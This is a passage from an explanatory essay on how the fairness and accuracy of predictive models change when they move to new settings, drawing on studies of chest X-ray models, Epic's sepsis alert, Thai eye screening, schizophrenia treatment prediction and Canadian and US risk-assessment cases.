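The program now misses about 30 of every 100 sick people in the second group and 12 of every 100 in the first. The program is 35 points better on severe cases than on mild ones, and the groups' shares of severe cases differ by 50 points, which multiplies out to a gap of 17.5 points (0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175). Auditors who compared the two groups at hospital A would have found no gap, because both groups had the same share of severe cases there. They could have found the program's weakness by comparing its results on severe and mild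 cases.

The second group's sick patients go home undiagnosed more than twice as often and lose most of the benefit of coming early, even though the program could be called fair because it gives two equally sick patients the same chance of a diagnosis. If bias is a feature of a system in use, as Friedman and Nissenbaum held, the program can be biased at clinic B and unbiased at hospital A. A developer who started at clinic B and moved the program to hospital A would see the gap vanish without having improved the program.

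### A common condition and a rare one

In the next example, a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent for everyone. The table shows what happens to 1,000 people when the condition is common and when it is rare.

| | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 180 | 18 |
| People without it whom the test flags | 80 | 98 |
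| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260, or 69% | 18 of 116, or 16% |

Suppose the condition affected 20 per cent of each group where the makers tested the system, but affects only 2 per cent of the second group in the new place. This is label shift within one group. The error rates are the same as before, but a warning about someone in the second group is now wrong about five times in six. This matters more if a warning leads to a fraud investigation than if it leads to a second blood test.

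Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out which kinds of fairness survive such a change. Let π be the frequency of the condition in a group, TPR the sensitivity, and FPR the share of people without the condition whom the system flags. Then:

share flagged = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

positive predictive value = π · TPR ÷ share flagged

If the condition continues to look the same within each group, TPR and FPR stay the same even when π changes. A model that has equal error rates in both groups (equalized odds) will therefore still have them. Equal predictive values and equal shares flagged (demographic parity) generally do not last. In the example, the share flagged in the second group falls from 26 to 11.6 per cent.

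Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful model can keep demographic parity only if the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other. In the example, each one-point change in π changes the share flagged by 0.8 points in both groups, so parity would last only if the condition became rarer by the same number of points in each.

The same arithmetic can also narrow a gap. Asiaee and Aryan resampled an income dataset to vary how often the outcome occurred in two groups. The gap between the shares of each group that an uncorrected model flagged was about 22 percentage points when the outcome frequencies were 8 and 45 per cent, but about 15 points when they were 20 and 25 per cent.

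### A measurement that means different things

Concept shift sometimes affects only some people. The kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, so doctors treat a high level in the blood as a sign of weak kidneys. A frail patient with little muscle produces less creatinine and can have a normal level even when the kidneys are failing. A model trained on patients with more muscle would underestimate the danger to frail patients on a ward for the elderly.

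Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, suggest this may explain a result from a German transplant centre. Their model predicted whether a transplanted kidney would fail within 360 days. On a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, it scored 0.72 for younger patients and 0.51 for older ones. The gap is only suggestive evidence, because that measure also depends on how often transplants fail in each group. The AUC, which doesn't depend on failure rates, differed much less (0.96 and 0.93).

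Concept shift is also harder to correct than label shift. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that answer only when they are confident enough, including one that handles users' requests. When the share of requests outside that system's scope rose to 30 per cent (label shift), only 75 per cent of its answers were right. Adjusting for the exact new frequencies raised this to 94 per cent, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. When only the link between requests and correct answers changed (concept shift), the system needed new labelled examples. These helped when the change was small, but the system again gave only about half as many answers. When the change was twice as large, the recalibrated system stopped answering altogether.

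### The threshold

Most systems turn a score into a decision by applying the same threshold to everybody. If one group's scores are higher overall, the model may rank patients equally well within each group but still flag more healthy people in the higher-scoring group.

This pattern is common in medical imaging. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that recorded patients' race. No model had a statistically significant race gap in AUC at either hospital. But at the shared threshold, 107 models had a significant race gap in false alarms at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 images without the disease. At the other, 54 models did, with a median of 6.

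Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that developers could examine the threshold for each group before they retrain a model, but they did not test such a correction. Since the gap was about twice as large at one hospital as at the other, group thresholds chosen at one might well be wrong for the other.

Their data also show that a comparison of ethnic groups can easily become a comparison of hospitals. All 552 Hispanic patients in the test data came from one hospital, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from the other. Pooling the two hospitals' data could make a difference between their scanners look like a difference between ethnic groups.

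### Taking a correction to another state

Developers can often remove a fairness gap in the setting where they develop a model, for example by giving each group its own threshold. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) tested whether such corrections work elsewhere. They trained models on one state's answers to a large US census survey to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then tested the models on that state and the other 49, with and without a correction that equalised the shares of Black and white people the model classed as high earners.

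Both accuracy and the gap could rise or fall unpredictably in a new state, and a model corrected to satisfy demographic parity in the state where it was trained could violate it elsewhere. This is partly to be expected from label shift, since the share of high earners in each group varies between states. Correcting a model to satisfy demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent in some states and by nearly 5 per cent in others.

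Using separate models and corrections for each state worked slightly better than correcting a single national model, but it requires enough local data. Without a correction, the national model's gap was 17.7 points. A single national correction reduced it to 0.3 points, with an accuracy of 79.2 per cent. The state-level approach brought the national gap about as close to zero, with an accuracy of 80.2 per cent.

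Time had a different effect from place. Ding and colleagues trained a national model on data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the fairness gap stayed almost constant, with and without corrections. They leave the reason open, but one plausible explanation is that the distribution of income between Black and white Americans changed less in those four years than it varies between states. If so, the result is weak evidence that the gap would stay constant through a recession or a change in the law.

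The same study shows that a gap can depend on exactly what a model predicts. Many researchers had tested fairness methods on a dataset from 1994, which also used an income threshold of $50,000. So few Black people earned that much in 1994 that a standard model could be right about most of them by predicting a low income. It was 91.4 per cent accurate for Black people and 85 per cent accurate overall. When Ding and colleagues varied the threshold, the size of the gaps and the accuracy lost by removing them changed considerably. A method that loses little accuracy on the 1994 task may therefore lose much more on a similar one.

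### Several changes at once

The worked examples each change one thing, but a real change of setting usually changes several. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from clinics in two American states. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's first three suggestions. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on further American cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

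They then looked for the cause. For each feature of the data, they asked whether it still differed between the countries after they had adjusted for the things that influence it. Three kinds of difference remained:

- The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40.
- Some conditions had different frequencies even among people of the same age and sex. Among women over 65, for example, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the American data.
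- The photographs differed even for the same condition in similar patients. For one common type of growth in older women, the median American case had three pictures and the median Colombian case had five.

Chance probably contributed to the Colombian gap. Lotfinia and colleagues note that the measured difference between the best and worst of several groups is above zero even when a model works equally well for all of them. The Colombian data also included only 128 women over 65. But chance is unlikely to account for most of a twelvefold increase.

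In a second experiment, Schrouff and colleagues kept to one Boston hospital and changed only the ward. They trained a model on 80 per cent of the records of 17,641 general intensive care patients to predict who would stay longer than three days. They then tested it on a held-out tenth of these patients and on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The gap in accuracy between men and women grew from 1 point in general intensive care to 2.7 points in the cardiac units. A gap can also stay the same size while the groups it disadvantages change. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among those for whom the model performed worst in general intensive care and among those for whom it performed best in the cardiac units.

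When the researchers adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates between age groups, the gap in accuracy on the general wards fell from 7 points to 0.8. On the cardiac wards, the same adjustment increased the gap to 11.4 points because it compensated for a pattern of errors that those wards did not have.

Schrouff and colleagues also list what has to stay the same for each kind of fairness to carry over to a new setting. Demographic parity carries over if the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same. Equalized odds carries over if the distribution of inputs stays the same among people in the same group who have the same outcome. Neither condition held in the two medical cases. For the intensive-care patients, the reason for admission probably affected almost everything about them, and the model was not given that information.

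### What made some X-ray models fairer elsewhere

In the largest of these experiments, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections. The models covered four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. Corrections for bias worked well on the Boston images. When ordinary models looked for an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those under 40. Some methods closed this gap with almost no loss of AUC.

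A small fairness gap in the original setting did not reliably predict a small gap elsewhere. The relation reversed in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, and was positive but weak in another 3. In the other 8, models that were fairer in the original setting tended to be fairer elsewhere, with a correlation as high as 0.98 for the combination of fluid around the lungs and age.

In one of their cases, a model trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate there. On the Boston images, this error was more common by 3.9 points among women and by 0.8 points among men, so the gap between the sexes grew to 3.2 points.

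The researchers also asked how a developer with no data from the new hospital should choose among models. Picking the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race worked better than picking the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital, which was a mediocre strategy. They measured this information by freezing each disease model and training a small second model to predict the attributes from its features. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient grouping, the models whose features contained the least of this information had smaller gaps on average. The training method with the best results penalises a model when a second network can predict a patient's group from its features.

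A likely explanation is that models use age, sex or race as a shortcut for disease, and that the link between these traits and disease differs between hospitals. The finding is an average, however, so it does not guarantee a good result in any one hospital. Removing information about these traits can also do harm. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, for instance, so a model that ignored it would be less useful.

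Yang and colleagues also found a trade-off within the setting where the models were trained. When recognising healthy X-rays, models with more equal error rates across groups had less equal calibration, so the same predicted probability corresponded to a different actual likelihood in different groups. When a condition is more common in one group than in another, no imperfect model can have both equal error rates and good calibration in every group. Developers have to choose between the two, and the better choice may differ between a hospital that acts on probabilities and one that acts on yes-or-no warnings.

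### Adding data from elsewhere

Training on more varied data is an obvious remedy, and it sometimes works. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on some 200,000 chest X-rays, then added its artificial X-rays to the real ones used to train a classifier. On images from another institution, the average AUC for five diseases rose by 5 per cent, and the gap in AUC between men and women shrank by 45 per cent. The generator had learned only from the original collection, so the improvement required no data from the other institution.

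This is good evidence that fairness can improve in a new setting without losing accuracy. But it concerns the ranking of patients, and the threshold results suggest that there can be large gaps in false alarms even when the rankings are equally good. In the same study's skin disease experiments, the generator also learned from undiagnosed photographs taken in the new places, and a developer may not have such photographs.

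Real data from other hospitals had more mixed effects. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained a model for each of 12 American hospitals, using 1,000 of its intensive-care patients. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital to the training data and tested the resulting model at the original hospital. At one hospital, every such addition improved accuracy for Black and white patients, but almost all of them reduced it for patients of other ethnicities. At another, additions helped white patients and sometimes hurt everyone else, even when the extra patients came from that hospital itself.

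Tan and colleagues found that increasing a group's share of the training data did not reliably help that group, and neither did choosing hospitals with similar patients. Accuracy for a group was more closely related to whether the model predicted the outcome about as often as it occurred in that group. The best results came from combining added data with recalibration. Each test used only 400 patients, so some of the variation between small groups is probably noise. Still, the results give good reason to measure how new data affects each group before assuming that it helps.

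### Guarantees and their conditions

Several recent proposals offer a proof that a model will stay fair under every change of a stated kind, not just on average. Each proof has to assume that something else stays fixed.

Asiaee and Aryan's result about error rates is one such guarantee. It holds however much the frequency of a condition changes in any group, as long as the condition still looks the same within each group. This assumption fails at Clinic B, because the second group's cases there are mostly mild. For demographic parity, which is not preserved under label shift, they propose a method that estimates the new frequencies from undiagnosed cases and then resets each group's threshold. In a simulation, the method reduced the gap between groups in the share of people flagged from 10.6 to 2 points, but increased the gap in error rates from about 3 to 15 points. The method also requires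 the user to know each person's group, which the law or missing records may prevent.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, make nearly the opposite assumption. They allow cases to look different, but the frequency of each combination of group and outcome has to stay the same. They also assume that the records of both are correct. Their certificate states that

|gap(Q)| ≤ ε for every distribution Q within distance δ of P

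where P is the original distribution. The distance is, roughly, how far one would have to alter the average case to turn P into Q. A developer chooses δ, and the method calculates the worst gap that any change of that size could produce.

It is hard to know which δ to choose. Suppose sick members of the second group make up 5 per cent of all patients, and a severe case differs from a mild one by one unit. To get from hospital A to clinic B, half of these people have to change from severe to mild, a distance of only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. A developer who had chosen a δ of 0.01 would have no guarantee at clinic B. Because large changes in a small group add little to the distance, a certificate that covers them may permit a very large gap for that group.

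A third approach allows only the mix of groups to change. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, give the example of a model that predicts a good outcome for 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another. If the second group makes up a share π of the population, the model predicts a good outcome for 0.8 − 0.4π of the whole population. This overall rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent as π rises from 0 to 1, but the gap between the groups stays at 40 points. A change in the mix alone therefore doesn't alter such gaps, although it changes how many people belong to the group with the lower rate.

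Their method combines models trained on different mixes of groups, so that both the gap and the total stay close to chosen values over a range of populations. It assumes that people within each group have the same characteristics and outcomes everywhere. The researchers tested the method by training on census data from California and applying the result to 11 other states. The total stayed closer to its target than with the other methods they compared, but it still varied somewhat. They attribute this to the states differing in more than their mix of groups.

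The move from the United States to Colombia would have violated the assumptions of all three approaches. The patients' ages and the frequency of their conditions changed, which Ehyaei and colleagues rule out. The photographs of a given condition also changed, which Asiaee and Aryan rule out. Taturyan and colleagues rule out both kinds of change. A clinic can check patients' ages from its own records, but to find out whether a disease looks the same in its patients, it needs a sample of them with reliable diagnoses, which leads back to the extrapolator's circle.

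## What has happened when systems in use met new places and people?

The experiments described so far mostly tested research models on stored data, so researchers could compare settings that differed in known ways. Cases from working hospitals and prisons are harder to interpret because the people, the equipment and the definition of success often change at the same time. A case may show that a system became less accurate, that it treated a group unfairly, or only that nobody had checked. Several of the best-known cases provide little evidence about unfairness.

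### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognise sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, released a model that gives every hospital patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, the company built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

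In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

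The move to Michigan may not explain all of the difference, because the researchers also changed the definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

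The change of definition matters to hospitals because Epic's model had learned to predict the cases that doctors noticed, at the time they noticed them, while hospitals wanted an earlier warning. Suresh and Guttag call this kind of mismatch deployment bias, and it would have arisen even if Michigan's patients had been identical to the original ones. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test in which the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients had received medical tests or treatment.

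One likely reason is that the model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. Antibiotics are a shortcut like the chest tube that indicated a collapsed lung, but doctors everywhere order them for suspected sepsis, so this shortcut could still work at a new hospital. It fails only in the hours before anyone suspects an infection, when an alarm would be most useful.

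Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, that each hospital should set its own, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of cases and would then have missed more. Changing the threshold would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold. Identifying the 183 patients is a real potential benefit, but the model flagged about 38 hospital stays for each of them.

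### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records before use. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. At each health system, they set the threshold at the score that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

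| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four sites. The old version's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the AUC of 0.63 from the earlier Michigan test was not a fixed property of the model.

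Large differences between the institutions remained even after local adjustment. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising infections patients already have when they arrive than those they develop in hospital, which are more complicated. The model did worst at the two large referral centres, where patients were sicker and stayed longer.

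Working practices also affected which patients the model could help. Following Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because such scores were unreliable. The test therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour, who made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10 per cent at Emory. The AUCs in the table exclude these patients, and part of the difference between the two hospitals may be due to how quickly they draw and process blood.

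The alerts could also have made the model look better than it is, because staff saw them, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived and every site had already been using alerts from the old one.

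The study is good evidence of variation between settings, but it cannot show how much accuracy the model lost in new settings, because no site ran it without adjustment.

### How the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the unadjusted second version at three hospitals in the Boston area. The model ran silently, so its scores could not influence treatment. The data covered 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis.

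The researchers first used the method common in medical journals, which gives each stay a single score. For a patient who developed sepsis, they took the highest score from the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86.

The researchers then judged the predictions as a nurse would see them. For each hour from the second after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUC across these hours, giving more weight to hours with more patients, was 0.62. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5 to 4 per cent, which means that false alerts rose from 6 to 24 for every true one.

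To see why the methods differ, suppose one patient goes home after four hours with a highest score of 10. Another stays for a week with scores between 20 and 40, and develops sepsis on day six. The first method compares a score of perhaps 40 with a score of 10 and counts the ranking as correct. But the second patient's scores were as high on day two as on day six, so they didn't indicate when the sepsis would start. The first method also ignores the false alerts from the earlier days, because they fall outside the eight-hour window.

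Real patients differed in much the same way. Half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than five hours, while half of those with sepsis lasted more than six days. A patient who leaves quickly has few chances to receive a high score. The first method also depends on when sepsis began, which clinicians do not know in advance.

Wong and colleagues had also scored individual predictions and found a much smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85 when looking 12 hours ahead. Their models benefited from local adjustment. They also seem to have pooled predictions from all hours, which probably helped because both high scores and sepsis are most common soon after arrival. Tuttle and colleagues accept that such results depend on these choices and that neither method can be used to establish conclusively how good the model is.

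Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for some hours to spare the staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often silenced a later true one.

The model, patients and hospital were the same for the 0.86 and the 0.62, but the second figure came from a harder question. A hospital that read the first figure in a brochure and then measured the second for itself might wrongly conclude that the model had failed to transfer.

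### Sepsis alerts and different groups

The main results of the 2021 test pooled all patients, but both 2026 studies looked at patient groups separately. Wong and colleagues compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity at each site. The model's performance in each group closely followed how common sepsis was in that group, and they found no other major differences between groups.

Tuttle and colleagues found little difference in the model's performance between men and women. Its sensitivity was 63 per cent for white patients and 60 per cent for Black patients, a small gap given that only 77 of the Black patients' stays involved sepsis. Age made a much larger difference. The AUC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. With the same threshold for everyone, the model falsely flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis and fewer than one in a hundred of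 the younger ones. It also missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases among younger patients (35 of 54), compared with a third among older patients.

Neither study shows that these measured gaps are unfair, since other illnesses may make sepsis harder to detect in older patients. The studies also didn't measure the same gaps where the model was first developed, so nobody can say whether moving the model created them. Whatever the cause, staff have more reason to ignore an alarm for an older patient.

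### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina's blood vessels and cause blindness, but treatment can often prevent the blindness if doctors find the damage in time. Thailand had about 1,500 eye doctors, only 200 of them retina specialists, for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. In its screening programme, a nurse photographed each patient's retina, made a first assessment and sent the image to an eye doctor for review. Google developed a deep learning system that could assess the photograph while the patient was still in the clinic. Such systems had achieved sensitivities and specificities above 90 per cent on collections of retinal images.

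Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed the system in use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. They studied the conditions around the model, where much of the trouble arose. The system did not assess photographs below a set quality standard. Clinics that could not darken a room properly produced dimmer pictures, and many of these failed the standard. A patient whose photograph failed might then have to see a specialist at a distant hospital, even if their eyes were healthy, and for some people this meant losing a day's work.

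Refusing a poor image is sensible if the alternative is a guess, but a refusal causes more difficulty in a small clinic an hour or more from the nearest specialist than in a well-equipped hospital, where staff can take another picture or call a colleague. The AUC does not measure this difficulty because it covers only the images that receive a score. Refusals plausibly burdened poor patients in remote places most, but the study did not compare groups, so it does not establish a fairness gap. It does show that a system can be highly accurate on its test images and still work badly for the clinic that uses it.

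The same country also provides one of the better examples of successful transfer. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later study, funded by Google and a Bangkok hospital, that compared the system's assessments of patients during the national screening programme with those of retina specialists. The system was right 79 per cent of the time when it flagged a patient and 95.5 per cent of the time when it cleared one, compared with 76 and 92.4 per cent for the specialists. The specialists caught 85 per cent of the cases and the system caught significantly more, with almost the same specificity.

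So the model's ability to read retinas carried over to Thai community clinics. The researchers still concluded that any large programme in a poorer country has to take account of local conditions and working practices. The two studies are compatible because one tested the accuracy of the model's answers and the other examined what it took to get them.

### Who will respond to treatment?

Psychiatrists would like to know in advance which people with schizophrenia will benefit from antipsychotic drugs, since only some do. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tried to predict this in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, using five international trials with 1,513 patients. Nobody was using their models to treat patients, but the study has become a standard warning about models in clinical use.

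The trials were about as comparable as separate trials can be. They used the same symptom scale, randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, and measured results after four weeks. The models used 217 facts about each patient to predict whether the symptoms would fall to a mild level. The researchers measured success by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

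| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients the model was trained on | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-back patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from a fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Chekroud and colleagues conclude that a model's good performance in one clinical context is little evidence of how it will perform on future patients. They suggest that the patients may have differed too much between trials, or that the trials may not have collected the most relevant data. The outcome may also depend on details of each trial that were the same for all its patients and so could not serve as predictors.

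The table suggests a more modest reading, however, because two thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 occurred within the trial. The figure dropped to 0.60 when the researchers moved from patients the model had seen to patients it had not. That drop is due to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data. Changing the trial can account for at most the remaining 0.06. The 0.60 is itself probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose whichever of 400 model settings did best on those held-back patients.

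Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, tested this explanation. They pooled the patients from 18 trials and drew training and test groups at random, so that the setting did not change. With 33 sensible predictors, two types of model had balanced accuracies of 0.58 and 0.61. The researchers then added random numbers as extra predictors to match the total in the earlier study, and the accuracies dropped to 0.54 and 0.53. Useless predictors alone could therefore produce results as poor as those of Chekroud and colleagues.

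They also trained models on 17 trials and tested them on the eighteenth, leaving out each trial in turn. In 16 of the 18 cases, the result was within the range they would expect if it made no difference which trial the patients came from. A combination of five models then reached 0.68 on three further trials not used in training. All these trials involved the same two closely related drugs, so the settings were not very different. Still, the results are strong evidence that the original failure was due more to having too many predictors and too few patients than to a change of place.

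*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes a similar result in another pair of patient groups. Some models were trained on 594 people with established schizophrenia and others on 323 people in their first episode of psychosis. Their balanced accuracy in predicting remission was between 62 and 69 per cent in the group they were trained on, and between 63.5 and 66 per cent in the other group. The models lost almost no accuracy in the other group, though they were not very accurate to begin with.

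### Risk scores and Indigenous prisoners

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the prison service had used to assess him. The Métis are one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and the tools had been developed and tested on mainly non-Indigenous populations. One tool was a checklist for psychopathy, and the others estimated the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. These questionnaires and scoring rules from psychology are older and simpler than machine learning, but using them involves the same inference from the people in the data to the person being assessed.

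Staff had considered the scores in deciding Ewert's security level, whether to recommend parole, and whether to let him leave the prison under escort. The prison service had known since 2000 of concerns about using the tools on Indigenous people, but had done no research into whether those concerns were justified.

At the trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that cultural differences probably affected the tools' accuracy for Indigenous prisoners to some degree. He could not say how much, or whether the effect was small enough to tolerate. A 2013 study suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending among Indigenous people, but Hart gave it little weight, partly because its sample was small. An expert for the government testified that the tools were valid, but the judge found that evidence of little help.

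The courts then disagreed about which side the lack of evidence should count against. The trial judge ruled for Ewert, but the Federal Court of Appeal overturned that decision because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results for Indigenous prisoners. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven votes to two that Ewert did not have to prove the scores were wrong, and that the prison service had broken a law requiring it to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The service had known of the concerns for years and had kept using the tools, even though research was feasible.

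The court did not find that the tools were biased. It rejected Ewert's constitutional equality claim because the evidence did not show that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment for them. It also rejected his claim that using the tools was arbitrary, because nobody had shown that the scores were unrelated to risk for Indigenous prisoners. The tools could also have underestimated risk, which the majority observed would endanger the public.

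The two dissenting judges read the law more narrowly. They took "information" to mean facts such as a prisoner's age or criminal record, so they thought the service only had to record the test scores correctly. They shared the majority's concern about the service's inaction, but thought Ewert should have challenged the particular decisions staff had made with the scores.

The ruling did not ban the tools or reverse any decision about Ewert. According to the court's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), he would still have to ask a court to review each decision he objected to. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* later concluded that there was enough evidence to use Static-99R, a revised version of one of the five tools, to assess Indigenous people's risk of sexual reoffending. There was not enough evidence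 to use Static-2002R, a related tool with a similar purpose, and nobody could have predicted without testing which of the two would pass.

The prison service has also tested instruments that Ewert did not challenge. *Revalidation of the custody rating scale for Indigenous men offenders*, by McKendy, Woodard and Keown, examined the scale that helps set a new prisoner's security level. *Criminal risk index validation for Indigenous and non-Indigenous men*, by Motiuk and Vuong, studied an index built from 38 facts about a person's criminal history. Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) responded to the prison ombudsman's request for better communication about research on assessment and classification.

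*Ewert* therefore established a failure to check the tools. The majority treated this as serious even without proof of bias because Indigenous prisoners in Canada are more likely than others to receive a high security rating and less likely to get early release, and policies that look neutral contribute to the gap. That history made the concern credible, although it does not show how much the five tools contributed. Ewert's own account of the case, *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, calls the underlying mistake the fallacy of division, the assumption that what holds for a whole population holds for each part of it.

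### Old scores and borrowed scores

A risk score can also become inaccurate in the court where it is already used, if conditions there change. Many courts in the United States use scores that estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date or be arrested again to help decide whether to release them before trial. Logan Koepke and David Robinson, in *Danger Ahead* (2018), argue that bail reforms make such scores out of date, and they call the resulting forecasts "zombie predictions". For instance, if a court starts sending text message reminders, fewer people will miss their hearings, but a model trained on records from before the reform will keep predicting the old rate.

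Suppose that 20 in every 100 people with a certain record used to miss court, and that only 12 do after the reform. The old model still gives each of them a risk of 20 per cent, so a judge who detains anyone above 15 per cent would jail all 100, although their true risk is now 12 per cent. This concept shift would also undermine the reform, because judges who followed the scores would keep detaining people whom the new services had made safe to release.

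Koepke and Robinson give a good reason to expect outdated scores to exaggerate risk, but they do not measure how much any particular score does so. The size of the error would depend on how well the reforms work, and a court could reduce it by recalibrating the score on cases from after the change. Reforms such as reminders and free transport may help poor defendants most, in which case an old score would exaggerate their risk most.

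Other scores stay accurate for their original purpose, but officials use them for a different one. The psychopathy checklist in *Ewert* was designed to assess a personality disorder, but the prison service also used it to predict reoffending. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered COMPAS, a commercial risk score developed to help corrections departments decide on supervision and treatment. A judge had referred to it when sentencing Eric Loomis to prison. The court allowed this as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and required future reports to warn judges of its limits, including that nobody had yet completed a study to validate it on Wisconsin's population.

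That warning is about accuracy, which a local study could check. The change of purpose raises a problem that would remain even if the score were perfectly accurate. A high score may be a good reason to offer someone drug treatment or closer supervision, but a sentence is also supposed to reflect what the person did. Two people who committed the same crime could receive different sentences because one is younger or has moved house more often.

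### Are the published failures typical?

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often systems fail, because people choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Suppose developers move 100 systems to new settings and 20 fail badly. If researchers publish half the failures and a tenth of the successes, readers will see 10 failures and 8 successes, and may conclude that most systems fail. If researchers instead publish half the successes and a tenth of the failures, readers will see 40 successes and 2 failures.

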